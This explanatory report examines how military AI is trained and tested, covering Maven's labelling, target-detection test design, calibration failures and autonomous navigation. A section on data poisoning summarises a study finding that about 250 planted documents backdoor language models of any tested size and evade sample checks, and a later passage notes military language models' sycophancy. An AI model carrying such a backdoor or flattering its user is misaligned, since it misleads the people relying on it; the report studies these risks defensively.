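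*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the Israeli military opens its systems to inspection. The broad denial is hard to accept because an officer of Unit 8200 described a tool that did much the same thing in the 2023 presentation. But the presentation cannot show how officers used such a tool after October 2023, and only the sources' word supports the claims about the labels and the 10%. A provenance record with the written definition of "operative" and the results of the sample check would settle much of the dispute.

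### Labellers who lack context

Early in Project Maven, in October 2017, Google sent aerial images for labelling to CrowdFlower, a company that splits work into small tasks for a large online workforce. The Intercept (2019) reports that the workers marked buildings, trees and other objects without knowing that they were working for Google or the military. Workers on such sites could earn as little as a dollar an hour.

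Workers can outline a building without knowing what the images are for, but the purpose matters in doubtful cases. They may have to decide whether a pickup truck with something bolted to its bed is a civilian vehicle, or whether to draw a box around all of an object half hidden by a tarpaulin or only the visible half. A worker who knows the images are for identifying weapons may decide differently from one who thinks they are for a driverless car, and a worker who doesn't know the purpose will guess, perhaps differently each time. The Intercept gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether any of this harmed Maven's models.

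Emails that The Intercept obtained show that results improved over the following month as engineers wrote better guidelines. Revising the guidelines was good management, but it left a collection in which early and late labels follow different rules. A developer who has recorded which version of the guidelines each label followed can find the early labels and redo them. Without that record, the developer has to relabel everything or accept the inconsistency.

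### Deliberately corrupted data

Anonymous crowd work and data from the open web also make it hard to rule out data poisoning, a form of sabotage in which an attacker plants material in a training set to make the resulting model misbehave. For years researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be practically impossible with the largest sets.

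*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others, found that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in language models of all four sizes tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. One hundred documents did not work reliably. The largest model needed no more corrupted documents than the smallest, even though it learned from more than 20 times as much clean text. The corrupted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

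The fault was harmless and made the model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. Anthropic states that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more damaging behaviour, which earlier work found harder to plant. The study also dealt with text, and a detector trained on labelled images may behave differently.

Even so, the result lowers what a reviewer can expect from inspecting a sample. If 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are bad, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of finding any of them. The result also weakens the suggestion in the NSA guidance, published five months earlier, to add clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. In the experiments, extra clean data made little difference. The guidance is sounder where it tells organisations to control who can add or change data, and to avoid web-crawled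 collections altogether if they lack the resources to vet them.

Its rule of thumb for telling sabotage from ordinary drift also needs care in military use. The rule is that a slow decline in performance more likely means drift, while an abrupt one more likely means an attack. But ordinary drift can also be abrupt, for example when the first snow of winter falls. And a hidden fault of the kind in the study causes no decline until someone triggers it.

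### Synthetic, public and combat data

Armies that don't have enough training images can make them, download them or collect them on the battlefield, and none of these sources is best in every respect.

Synthetic images come from simulation software or an image generator. A simulator gives exact labels because the software placed the vehicle, and the developer can log every setting. It can also supply views that nobody has photographed. But simulated images are not fully realistic, and a model might learn the simulator's quirks, just as other models learned the grass. Shaya thinks that simulated radar images could help fill gaps in a reference collection, but notes that they still differ from measured ones and would need their own control experiments.

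Public collections are cheap, and outsiders can check them, which is how the MSTAR shortcut was discovered. But opponents can download them too, and the collections rarely contain the targets an army is looking for. ATRNet-STAR, the largest public set of radar vehicle images that Shaya knows of, covers cars, buses, trucks and a few special vehicles, all civilian.

Combat data, such as the footage Ukraine has collected, show the right equipment in the right surroundings, often under camouflage, but ground truth is hard to establish. On a test range someone can walk up to the vehicle to confirm what it is, while over enemy territory the label is usually an analyst's reading of the same picture the model will learn from. The footage also over-represents whatever the operators managed to find. If they overlooked vehicles under nets, the next model will learn from the labels to overlook them too.

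It seems sensible to accept training images from all three sources, mark each image with its source, and reserve images with independently confirmed labels for testing.

### Commercial models with undisclosed data

Many military products now include a foundation model, a general-purpose model that a company trains on enormous amounts of text or images and that customers adapt to their own tasks. The buyer usually has no record of that training data to review. According to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, some of the models that companies offer to the military were trained on commercial data, with military data used only in the later adaptation.

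Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial models may be unsuitable for military work, including finding targets, because buyers cannot trace the data or the people used to train them. Armed forces and safety engineers require traceability, meaning documentation of everything that went into a system during development, so that they can show that nobody compromised it. Commercial developers gather text and personal data from the web and from data brokers, and employ many people to label data and rate answers. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that later training on military data does not solve the problem, because attackers can get around whatever it adds. They conclude that it "may be impossible" to give the assurance that military use needs, and that armed forces may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

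They admit that a model built solely for the military would still make errors, so their argument is about assurance. It doesn't show that commercial models identify targets less accurately than others. They cite Lavender as a precedent for the harm that errors can do, but make clear that it is not a foundation model, a point that Defense One's article gets wrong.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for traceable data, but Defense One describes them as a voluntary framework with workarounds. The NSA guidance advises caution with any foundation model whose developer gives no assurances about its data. It also suggests that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate, though this would cover only data known to be compromised. The agencies describe filtering web-scale data as a best-effort task for which nobody can yet prescribe precise methods.

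Supporters of commercial models can argue that testing makes disclosure unnecessary, because an army wants to know what a model does and can find out by trying it. They can add that no one could read a large model's training data anyway. MSTAR partly supports this argument, since its images had been public for years and it still took experiments to expose the shortcut.

An army that collects new images after the supplier has finished the model, and keeps them to itself, can measure how well the model performs in the conditions those images cover without knowing anything about its training. With older images, the army cannot tell whether the model was trained on them, and if it was, the score partly measures memory. The choice of test also matters. Shaya compared an ordinary network with a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images, and both scored 99.1% on MSTAR, the usual test.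 With the vehicles covered, the foundation model scored 79% and the ordinary network 73%, so the foundation model had learned more from the background, which the MSTAR scores did not reveal.

Testing cannot rule out hidden faults. Ten thousand trials without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. They would not show how the model handles an input that an opponent has prepared and the testers have never seen. Only control over the data and the people who handled them makes such a fault less likely, and a buyer who cannot trace either cannot judge that control.

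Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that testing a model's general capabilities is no substitute for showing that it is safe enough for a specific use. They also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Armies will compare AI with people anyway, and that seems fair for average accuracy. It is less fair for sabotage, because a fault planted in one model is present in every copy, while a compromised analyst does only one person's work.

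The strength of the objection depends on the task. If a model with unknown training data summarises reports that an analyst will read in full anyway, good tests may be enough. If it ranks targets faster than anyone can check them, errors from a hidden fault could reach the strike list unnoticed, and an evaluator would have good reason to refuse approval until the supplier opens its records.

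## Testing target identification before use

A provenance record lets a tester work out which images a model has learned from and which could test it fairly. Most of the work in building a test goes into choosing images that differ from the training set as much as images from the field will.

### Holding back whole places, dates and sensors

Testers usually shuffle all the labelled images and set a fifth of them aside for testing, but that leaves near-copies, such as neighbouring frames from one drone video, in both the training and test sets. They can prevent this by holding back whole groups, such as every image from two of ten sites, every image from the last three months, and every image from one type of camera. In Shaya's radar experiments, a network scored 97% on new images from the scenes it had trained on and 23% on new scenes.

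Images from the held-back sites test the model in a new place, those from the late dates test it in a new season or on newly painted vehicles, and those from the held-back camera test it on a camera it was not trained on, as when a crew fits a different one. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the National Academies' scientific advice to the US Air Force, warns that even a sensor software update can shift the data, so testers should group images by software version too. It also notes that a model trained without images from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in the cold, which a shuffled test set would not reveal.

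When developers hold back sites for testing, they lose training images, often from the places that were hardest to photograph. With ten sites, one compromise is to train the model ten times, each time leaving out a different site and testing on it, and then train the final version on all ten. If the model scores 85% at nine sites and 20% at the tenth, its score at an eleventh site is hard to predict from the average. Someone still has to test the final version at a site that none of the ten rounds used.

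Grouping also affects how much evidence a test set contains. Suppose a test set has 100 frames each of 100 vehicles, or 10,000 frames in total. If the model nearly always gets all the frames of a vehicle right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent trials. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between results for the same vehicle. If m is 100 and ρ is 0.9, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 111 independent trials.

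### Keeping the test set from the developer

When developers use a test set to choose between models, the Winning models' scores tend to overstate their accuracy, even if the developers are honest. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine. The review does not describe how the project chose them, but suppose all 1,500 were right 70% of the time and the team tested each on a different set of 200 images. Through luck alone, the best two dozen would average about 78% on those tests, but they would average 70% on new images.

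It is better for a separate organisation to hold the test images, run the model itself, limit the number of attempts and return only the scores, because a developer who sees the failed images can fix the model's errors on those images without fixing any others. But developers need to see some failures to repair the faults behind them, so the testers can release some of the failed images if they retire them from the test and replace them.

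### Scores for each condition and class

Testers need to score each type of object and each kind of weather separately. Civilian objects need their own rows because labelling an ambulance as military can do more harm than missing a tank. The table gives results from an imaginary test of 1,000 vehicles.

| True object | Number in the test | Labelled military | Share labelled military |
|---|---|---|---|
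| Armoured vehicle | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Car | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Farm truck | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Ambulance | 20 | 8 | 40% |

This detector classifies about 94% of all vehicles correctly and labels only 3.5% of the civilian ones as military. Both figures would look good in a summary but hide the problem with ambulances. Because the test included only 20 ambulances, the true rate behind the 40% figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. A tester should include far more ambulances than their share of traffic would suggest.

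Some models have too few classes for any test to reveal the errors that matter. Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft, which built algorithms for Maven, at one early stage found finer distinctions too hard and cut the classes to "people" and "vehicles". The objects could be as small as three pixels. The aim had been to distinguish men, women and children, and experienced analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. A model with two classes could have scored 100% without helping anyone make either distinction. The classes for a test should therefore be based on the decision the commander has to make.

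The test set also needs pictures with nothing military in them. *Point, click, destroy* reports that early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia, and mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings in Afghanistan. A tester who used only close-ups of vehicles would never find such errors. Since most ground is empty, false alarms per square kilometre is a useful measure. The same review reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, an area of 20 by 20 kilometres would produce 4,000 false alarms. If the area held 200 real targets and the software found them all, fewer than one alert in twenty would be correct.

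### Calibration and the Air Force's missile detector

To measure calibration, a tester sorts the detections into bands by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each band. For example, a model might make 400 detections at about 70% confidence and 600 at about 90%, and be right 70% of the time in both bands. The gap is zero in the first band and 20 points in the second, so the calibration error is 12 points.

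In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental targeting program that performed well in perfect conditions. As he explained in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%, a gap of about 65 points.

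The angle matters because a camera captures less of an object's height as its view gets steeper. Simpson gave no exact angles, but from 30° above the horizontal, for example, a camera captures 87% of a launcher's height, including the wheels and the missile's profile. From 85° it captures 9%, and the launcher looks like a long rectangle. A model that had learned to rely on the profile would have almost none of it left to detect.

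Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, calls such failures brittleness and says they occur when too many training images come from one vantage point. That explanation is plausible here, but the sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so it is unclear from the published account how much each contributed. A tester could find out by changing one factor at a time.

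A typical classifier can give high confidence scores to images from a view it never learned because it divides 100% among the classes on its list, and the list has no entry for an unfamiliar view. Developers can correct the scores by rescaling them against fresh labelled images. But a correction based on oblique images may be useless for overhead ones, so testers have to measure calibration separately for each condition too.

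The Air Force did find this fault in a test. If it had reserved only oblique images for testing, the system might have received an excellent score and gone into service.

### Maven's first models in Somalia

Maven's users discovered its early faults during operations. The deputy secretary of defense wanted AI in real use by the end of 2017, and that December the team took its models to Baledogle, a Somali air base used by US special forces. The operators soon disconnected the software. It "may as well have been in a closet", Manson writes in her book, which Kraus reviewed.

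She gave three reasons in her interview with Hendrix: the models fitted badly into the base's old computer systems, they marked almost everything, and their boxes flickered. The boxes flickered because the software examined each video frame separately. At 30 frames a second, a model that finds an object in 80% of frames would miss it in six frames every second. Errors tend to cluster in neighbouring frames, so the real flicker was probably slower. A per-frame score would not have revealed the flicker, but an analyst watching the video for one minute would have noticed it.

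Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work. They tested different displays, such as a box around a person and a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. But Kraus writes that the detections were wrong more than half the time. A tool with that error rate can still be useful if people check each alert and missing a person could lead to deaths.

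According to Shabibi, Maven's developers first trained the models on drone footage from Somalia. If so, unfamiliar terrain cannot be the main reason for the failures, and the developers could probably have found most of them by showing a few analysts some unused Somali footage. The models did worse elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Manson's book, reports that the first generation scored below 30% in new terrain, and sometimes below 10%.

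Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran Maven until late 2021, deliberately fielded its software early. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) recounts his argument that armies could improve AI only by getting it onto the battlefield before it was ready or reliable, and that soldiers would learn to use and trust it there. The team learned about the flickering boxes from users, which partly supports his argument. But a team can learn the same thing by running the software on live video on a separate screen, while nobody acts on its output.

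Errors are also hard to measure in war. Bot Mutiny reports that the monitoring group Airwars documented at least 25 civilian deaths from 64 alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived, and at least 79 from 153 strikes in the two years after, a rise from 0.39 to 0.52 deaths per strike. These figures can't establish whether Maven contributed to the rise or whether it was safe, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes shortly beforehand and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

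### From desert to jungle and sea

Maven's models had the Air Force's problem on a larger scale when they moved to the Pacific. *Point, click, destroy* reports a success rate of 30% in the jungle of the Philippines, compared with 70% on the dusty ground of Afghanistan. Work at sea needed different data altogether. When the project's team tried to build an algorithm for finding submarines, they discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

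In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, Manson told The Wire China. The team later demonstrated to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. A demonstration is very weak evidence of reliability, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds only 5% of the time. Manson said on a podcast with Bateman that the algorithms "sometimes" recognised the destroyer.

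A drop of sea spray on a boat's only lens could interrupt tracking. The effort to put the algorithms on drones also failed, partly because the algorithms arrived late and drone makers preferred their own. A test on stored images would have missed these problems. To find them, testers have to run the model on the drone's own computer and camera, including with a wet lens.

### How many trials a low error rate requires

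If a system makes a wrong identification with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a test with no errors. The result is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials with no errors, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%.

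US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran. The last column shows how many errors each error rate would produce across 13,000 targets if software had identified all of them and nobody had caught the errors.

| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 13,000 targets at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
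| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If the system makes one error, the tester needs about 475 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1% limit on the error rate. A system with a true error rate of only 0.1% has about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 300 trials, so a tester who allows no errors will sometimes reject a good system.

The formula applies only to the conditions tested. If a detector has to work in four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and five terrains, at four viewing angles and three levels of concealment, there are 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 720 combinations. To support a claim that the error rate is no higher than 1% in each combination, testers would need 300 trials per combination without an error, or 216,000 in total. At 50 trials a day, this would take almost twelve years, and they would have to repeat the work for each type of target.

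Drawing 300 trials at random from all 720 combinations would also support an overall error rate of 1%, but at least 420 combinations would go untested. If the system always failed in one combination and all 720 were equally common, the overall error rate would be 0.14%, but a unit that spent a month in those conditions would get only errors. The 300 trials would not include that combination about two times in three.

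### Ways to reduce the number of trials

A team could run all 216,000 trials quickly in a simulator, but the results are reliable only if simulated images cause the same errors as real ones. The team can check this by running real trials in perhaps 20 of the combinations and comparing the results, though agreement in clear weather does not guarantee agreement in fog. If the developer also trained the model on images from that simulator, the test images will resemble the training images, which is the same weakness that a shuffled test set has.

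Risk-based sampling concentrates real trials where errors are most likely or would do most harm, such as at dusk near a town. It assumes that the tester can guess where the model is weak, which may be hard because the journalist who reported the Air Force case described the change that caused the failure as subtle. A more systematic version covers every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Roughly 20 well-chosen combinations can include every pairing of weather with light, terrain with angle and so on, reducing the total to about 6,000 trials. This assumes that no failure requires more than two conditions together. A model that handles any two of haze, dusk and nets might still fail when all three occur at once.

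Narrower operating limits reduce the amount of testing needed. If the army approves the detector only for desert in daylight, in two kinds of weather, from two angles and at two levels of concealment, eight combinations remain. Testing them takes 2,400 trials, or 48 days at the same pace. This approach assumes that units stay within the limits and notice when they leave them, and the army has to test again before it uses the detector elsewhere.

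The soundest basis for approval seems to be to restrict the system to a narrow range of conditions and test it in real trials within that range. This assumes that the system will be used only in those conditions, which a commander can influence. Simulation is most useful for finding combinations of conditions that might cause errors, so that they can be tested in real trials.

### Testing the people and the software together

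*Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who noticed a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Noticing the shepherd took him 40 seconds. When the military ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is a good argument for using such software, but it comes from one video, and the review does not mention how many other things the software marked.

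A 2019 strike in Syria shows why a correct detection is not enough. According to Shabibi, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were in the vehicle, on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle and the failure was in deciding who was inside, which a test of detection alone would not have caught.

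*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey) argues that evaluators should test the model together with its data, interface, operators, command structure and tempo. Tempo alone can change the result. Suppose a model is wrong in ten of every hundred alerts. Operators with several minutes for each alert might catch eight of the ten errors, while operators with 20 seconds might catch only two. Eight errors would then get through instead of two, even though the model and its test score are the same.

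There are also fewer people who might catch an error. Manson says in *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used to have people at six steps of its targeting process. With Maven, people were fully involved in only two steps, deciding to act and acting, though they could supervise the machine at another. One officer described to her how he agreed with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

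Testers can measure how well people catch errors by planting known errors in an exercise, including civilian objects labelled as military. The operators should be ordinary users with the real display, and the alerts should arrive at the rate expected in war. The testers then count how many planted errors reach the strike list and how many genuine targets the operators reject. They should also run teams without the software to get the human baseline that Maven lacked. The difference between the teams may reveal automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

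Operators who meet a planted error every few minutes during an exercise will be more alert than they would be in a real operations room, where errors are rare. If the testers plant errors as rarely as they occur in war, the exercise has to be very long. Even if operators catch 300 out of 300 planted errors, the result supports a miss rate of at most 1%, and only for the kinds of error the testers thought of.

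Military exercises often measure speed rather than accuracy. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that two tools, including a map layer of civilian surroundings for Maven, cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. They point out that nobody has independently verified this claim and that saving time doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. The testers could also have measured accuracy by counting how many schools and clinics each team identified correctly.

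### Why language models are harder to test

A program can mark an image model's answers because they come from a fixed list of classes. When a language model summarises ten reports, a person has to check every claim against the reports and look for important omissions. The language model's answer may also change with the wording of the question, or even when somebody asks the same question twice. If testers ask 300 questions in five wordings, and use each wording five times, they have 7,500 answers to mark but still only 300 separate questions.

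The 3/n rule is also harder to apply to a language model than to a detector, because it assumes that the test trials come from the same population as the cases that arise in use. For a detector, testers can describe that population by terrain, weather and vehicle type. Nobody has a comparable list of what officers will ask a language model during a war. Testers could take questions from military exercises, and limiting the model to a few set tasks would make the population easier to define.

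According to a summary of her interview with the broadcaster GZERO, Manson says the US military knows that these models are prone to sycophancy, escalation, bias and hallucination, but does "not yet have sufficient fixes". A sycophantic model tends to agree with its user, so the operator's opinion can affect the result. Testers can measure this by giving all operators the same evidence and having half of them enter "What is at this site?" and the other half "Confirm that this site is a launcher". Shoker and Dorsey add that the companies' own safety tests leave out military decision support and the laws of war, so a buyer can't rely on those tests in place of its own.

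An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. If 20 people each checked targets for twelve hours a day, they would have more than 14 minutes for each target at 1,000 a day and less than three minutes at 5,000. An exercise run at 1,000 targets a day would therefore overstate how many errors people catch at 5,000.

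Short trials provide limited evidence of an AI tool's reliability. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a team observed no hallucinations in an Air Force experiment comparing people with AI tools. Planning algorithms had made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. The colonel who described the experiment warned that the human operators were deliberately given unfamiliar problems and only one hour to solve them. If the AI produced 30 plans without an error in such a trial, the result would still be compatible with an error rate of one in ten.

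## Testing autonomous navigation and setting its limits

Testers can measure a navigation system's error in metres by comparing the position the vehicle calculates with its true position. In a trial, the true position usually comes from a satellite receiver whose readings do not reach the navigation software. The error depends on the time and distance travelled since the vehicle's last reliable fix and on the terrain it crossed, so an accuracy figure means little unless testers report all three.

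Opponents can jam satellite signals or send false ones, and in either case the vehicle has to rely on motion sensors, cameras and stored maps. A jammed receiver reports no position, but one that picks up false signals keeps reporting a position that looks normal. The software can compare that position with one it calculates from other sensors. A large difference suggests a false signal, though a small difference may be mistaken for ordinary error.

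### Motion sensors

An accelerometer measures acceleration and a gyroscope measures rotation. The software adds up acceleration over time to get speed, then adds up speed to get position. If the accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, of b, the speed is wrong by bt after t seconds and the position by ½bt². A bias of one thousandth of gravity, about 0.0098 metres per second squared, gives a position error of about 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

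The formula is a short-term approximation. Because the Earth is round, the calculated direction of gravity changes as the calculated position moves away from the true one, and this counteracts the bias. After an hour the formula gives a position error of 64 kilometres, while a calculation that allows for the Earth's curve gives about 8.

Position errors from gyroscopes start smaller but grow faster. A biased gyroscope tilts the calculated horizontal, so part of gravity registers as sideways acceleration, and the position error grows with the cube of time. A bias of one degree per hour causes an error of less than 2 metres after a minute but about 1.7 kilometres after ten. However, motion sensors work in darkness, over water and in snow, and jamming does not affect them.

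### Visual odometry

Visual odometry estimates motion from successive camera images. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a rock, finds them again in a later image and calculates how the camera moved. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly*, NASA's Ingenuity helicopter did this on Mars with a downward-pointing camera that took 30 images a second. A single camera cannot distinguish a short movement close to the ground from a long one high above it, so the software also needs the camera's height, a second camera or motion sensors.

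The position error grows mainly with distance. If it is 1% of the distance travelled, a vehicle is 200 metres off after 20 kilometres, whether the trip took ten minutes or two hours. Direction matters as much as distance, since a one-degree heading error puts the vehicle 350 metres to one side over the same 20 kilometres.

A camera with two lenses judges depth from the small shift of a point between its two images, and it measures nearby points most accurately. If the lenses are 12 centimetres apart and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, an error of one pixel in that shift changes the measured depth by about 20 centimetres for a point 5 metres away and by about 20 metres for a point 50 metres away. A ground vehicle that loses sight of detail on the road ahead and can follow only distant trees will therefore measure its own speed badly.

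### Matching the view to a map

Matching the camera view to a stored map gives an absolute position, so each good match removes the error built up since the previous one. *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* (2025), a benchmark of 18,000 drone images, breaks the process into steps. The software searches the map for the images most like the current view, pairs points in the view with points on the map, and calculates where the camera must have been for the pairs to line up.

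Large maps make this harder because more places look alike. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) presents a system that compares the buildings in a drone's view with a map of building outlines. The system located the drone on all seven flights when the search radius was 6 or 9 kilometres, and on five of the seven when it was 12. Doubling the radius from 6 to 12 kilometres quadruples the search area to about 450 square kilometres. With so few flights, even seven successes out of seven are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 65%.

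Building outlines stay the same when leaves fall, so they are a sensible choice for a map that has to last. But they are useless over farmland or desert, and in a war they can change in a day. If artillery has flattened a town since the survey, the software will either find no match or match the ruins to the wrong street.

Flying height changes the view too. A house that spans 200 pixels from 100 metres up spans 40 from 500 metres. At low altitude, a tilted camera also records walls, which do not appear in a satellite image taken from overhead. Researchers have begun to collect images that cover these differences. The dataset in *SWA-PF* (2025) contains flights at 100 to 500 metres over 14 university campuses in Hangzhou and one area of 2 by 2 kilometres. The paper criticises an earlier collection for its narrow range of heights. *Towards Lifelong Aerial Autonomy* (2026) covers 21 drone missions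 over two districts of Qingdao, with changes in season, light, buildings, height and camera. Both collections were recorded in and around Chinese cities, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that a system can navigate over forest or steppe.

*VISTA* (2025) compared a new method for recognising places with older ones, using flights along the same route in different seasons. All the older methods did significantly worse as the seasonal gap between flights grew. The new method recognised up to 42.8% more places than the next best at the same precision. The older methods also discarded the stretches over water, where they had nothing to match. An evaluator should therefore check how much of the route a score covers, because a drone must also navigate the stretches left out.

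### A year in a subarctic forest

In *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public figures on how seasons affect navigation. They took a half-tonne robot along each of six routes in a Quebec forest nine to twelve times, in temperatures from −34 to 25 °C, and recorded 64 kilometres of data. They ran nine navigation methods on the recordings and measured the error over stretches of 100 to 300 metres.

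| Method | Average error in the forest | Error reported elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel rotation and motion sensors | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Laser scanner (2Fast-2Lamaa) | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Two-lens camera (cuVSLAM) | 8.7% | 0.29% |
| Radar (ORORA) | 13% | 4.05% |

The camera method in the table was the best of the three the researchers tested, but its error was 30 times the figure its developers had published, and counting wheel turns worked better. The ratios are rough because the earlier tests used somewhat different measures and other vehicles. The forest figures may also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in use, because the researchers processed every image in turn afterwards, while software on a moving vehicle has to keep up with incoming images.

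Snow caused most of the decline in the camera methods' performance. In summer, cuVSLAM found about three quarters of its points in the lower half of the image, where the ground is close. In winter, it found only 0.8% of them there, because fresh snow is smooth and white, and the software had to follow the distant trees. The effect was weaker on ploughed roads. A rear camera kept more of its points because the software could follow the robot's own tracks. One method had to stop early on a night run.

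The cameras did even worse with a stored map. The researchers made maps in June, October and January and tested them on other days. One camera method lost its place within the first 100 metres every time, and the other could not start, even when the map and the drive came from the same season. With a map from another season, the best laser method's errors were mostly under 2%, but another's reached 44.5% when it used a summer map in winter. These results come from a ground robot on forest roads that all look alike, and a drone with a wider view might do better.

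Laser scanners emit light that an opponent may detect, and they add weight and cost. An army can reasonably choose cameras instead for small drones, as long as it tests them over snow before relying on them there.

### Ingenuity

NASA built the Ingenuity helicopter for up to five test flights over 30 days, but it flew 72 times in almost three years. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) explains that engineers had designed its navigation for flat ground with plenty of pebbles. By its last flights, the helicopter had reached steep sand ripples with few features.

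*The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes how the helicopter's software stored points from a reference image and tracked them through later images, rather than simply comparing each image with the one before. It used the points' movement to correct the drift of the motion sensors. When too few points still matched, the software took a new reference image, but bare sand provided few points to track.

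The trouble developed over three flights:

- On Flight 70, on 22 December 2023, the navigation system was "starting to struggle", as the project's chief engineer told SpaceNews, but its performance was still within the range of past flights.
- On Flight 71, poor tracking led to an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for, and appeared undamaged.
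- On Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, controllers planned a short vertical hop to get their bearings. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later the software could no longer find enough points to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground, with broken rotor blades.

Photographs indicate that the helicopter again landed with high sideways speed. Investigators think it most likely hit the slope of a ripple and tipped, and that the sudden movement overloaded the spinning blades. But the order of events is uncertain. The pilot, Håvard Grip, told SpaceNews that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 might have broken the blades just before touchdown.

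Position drift did little harm here because the helicopter was only hopping up and down. But it needed an accurate speed estimate to land safely, and its estimate was wrong. A test that measures only the final distance from the target can miss this kind of fault, so evaluators should also ask for the speed error at landing.

Engineers knew about the hazard before Ingenuity flew. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes Martian dunes with too little texture for visual navigation, and a case in which a rover's visual odometry failed for that reason. Comparing Flight 70 with past flights, as the chief engineer did, is an unreliable way to set a limit, because each successful flight over ground with little texture makes the next one look normal. A minimum number of tracked points, set from tests before the first flight, would have been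 a firmer limit.

The team had good reasons to keep flying, though. The helicopter had outlived its planned mission many times over, nobody was underneath it, and after Flight 71 it was on sand that it could leave only by taking off. A commander would have far less justification for making the same choice with an armed drone over a town.

Software faults can cause similar problems even over suitable terrain. IEEE Spectrum reports that on a flight in 2021, Ingenuity lost a single image from the stream it used to estimate its speed and position, and flew erratically for the rest of the flight. It still landed within five metres of its target.

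### Ground vehicles off the road

A ground vehicle must locate itself and judge which ground it can cross, since it can drive into a ditch even when its position is accurate to the centimetre. Trials often test one of these abilities while supplying the other. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes trials in which a light off-road vehicle drove at speed with both supplied, using corrected satellite signals accurate to about 4 centimetres and a map of the terrain and obstacles provided in advance. The results apply to steering and avoiding rollovers, but they are not evidence that the vehicle could find its way through unknown ground under jamming.

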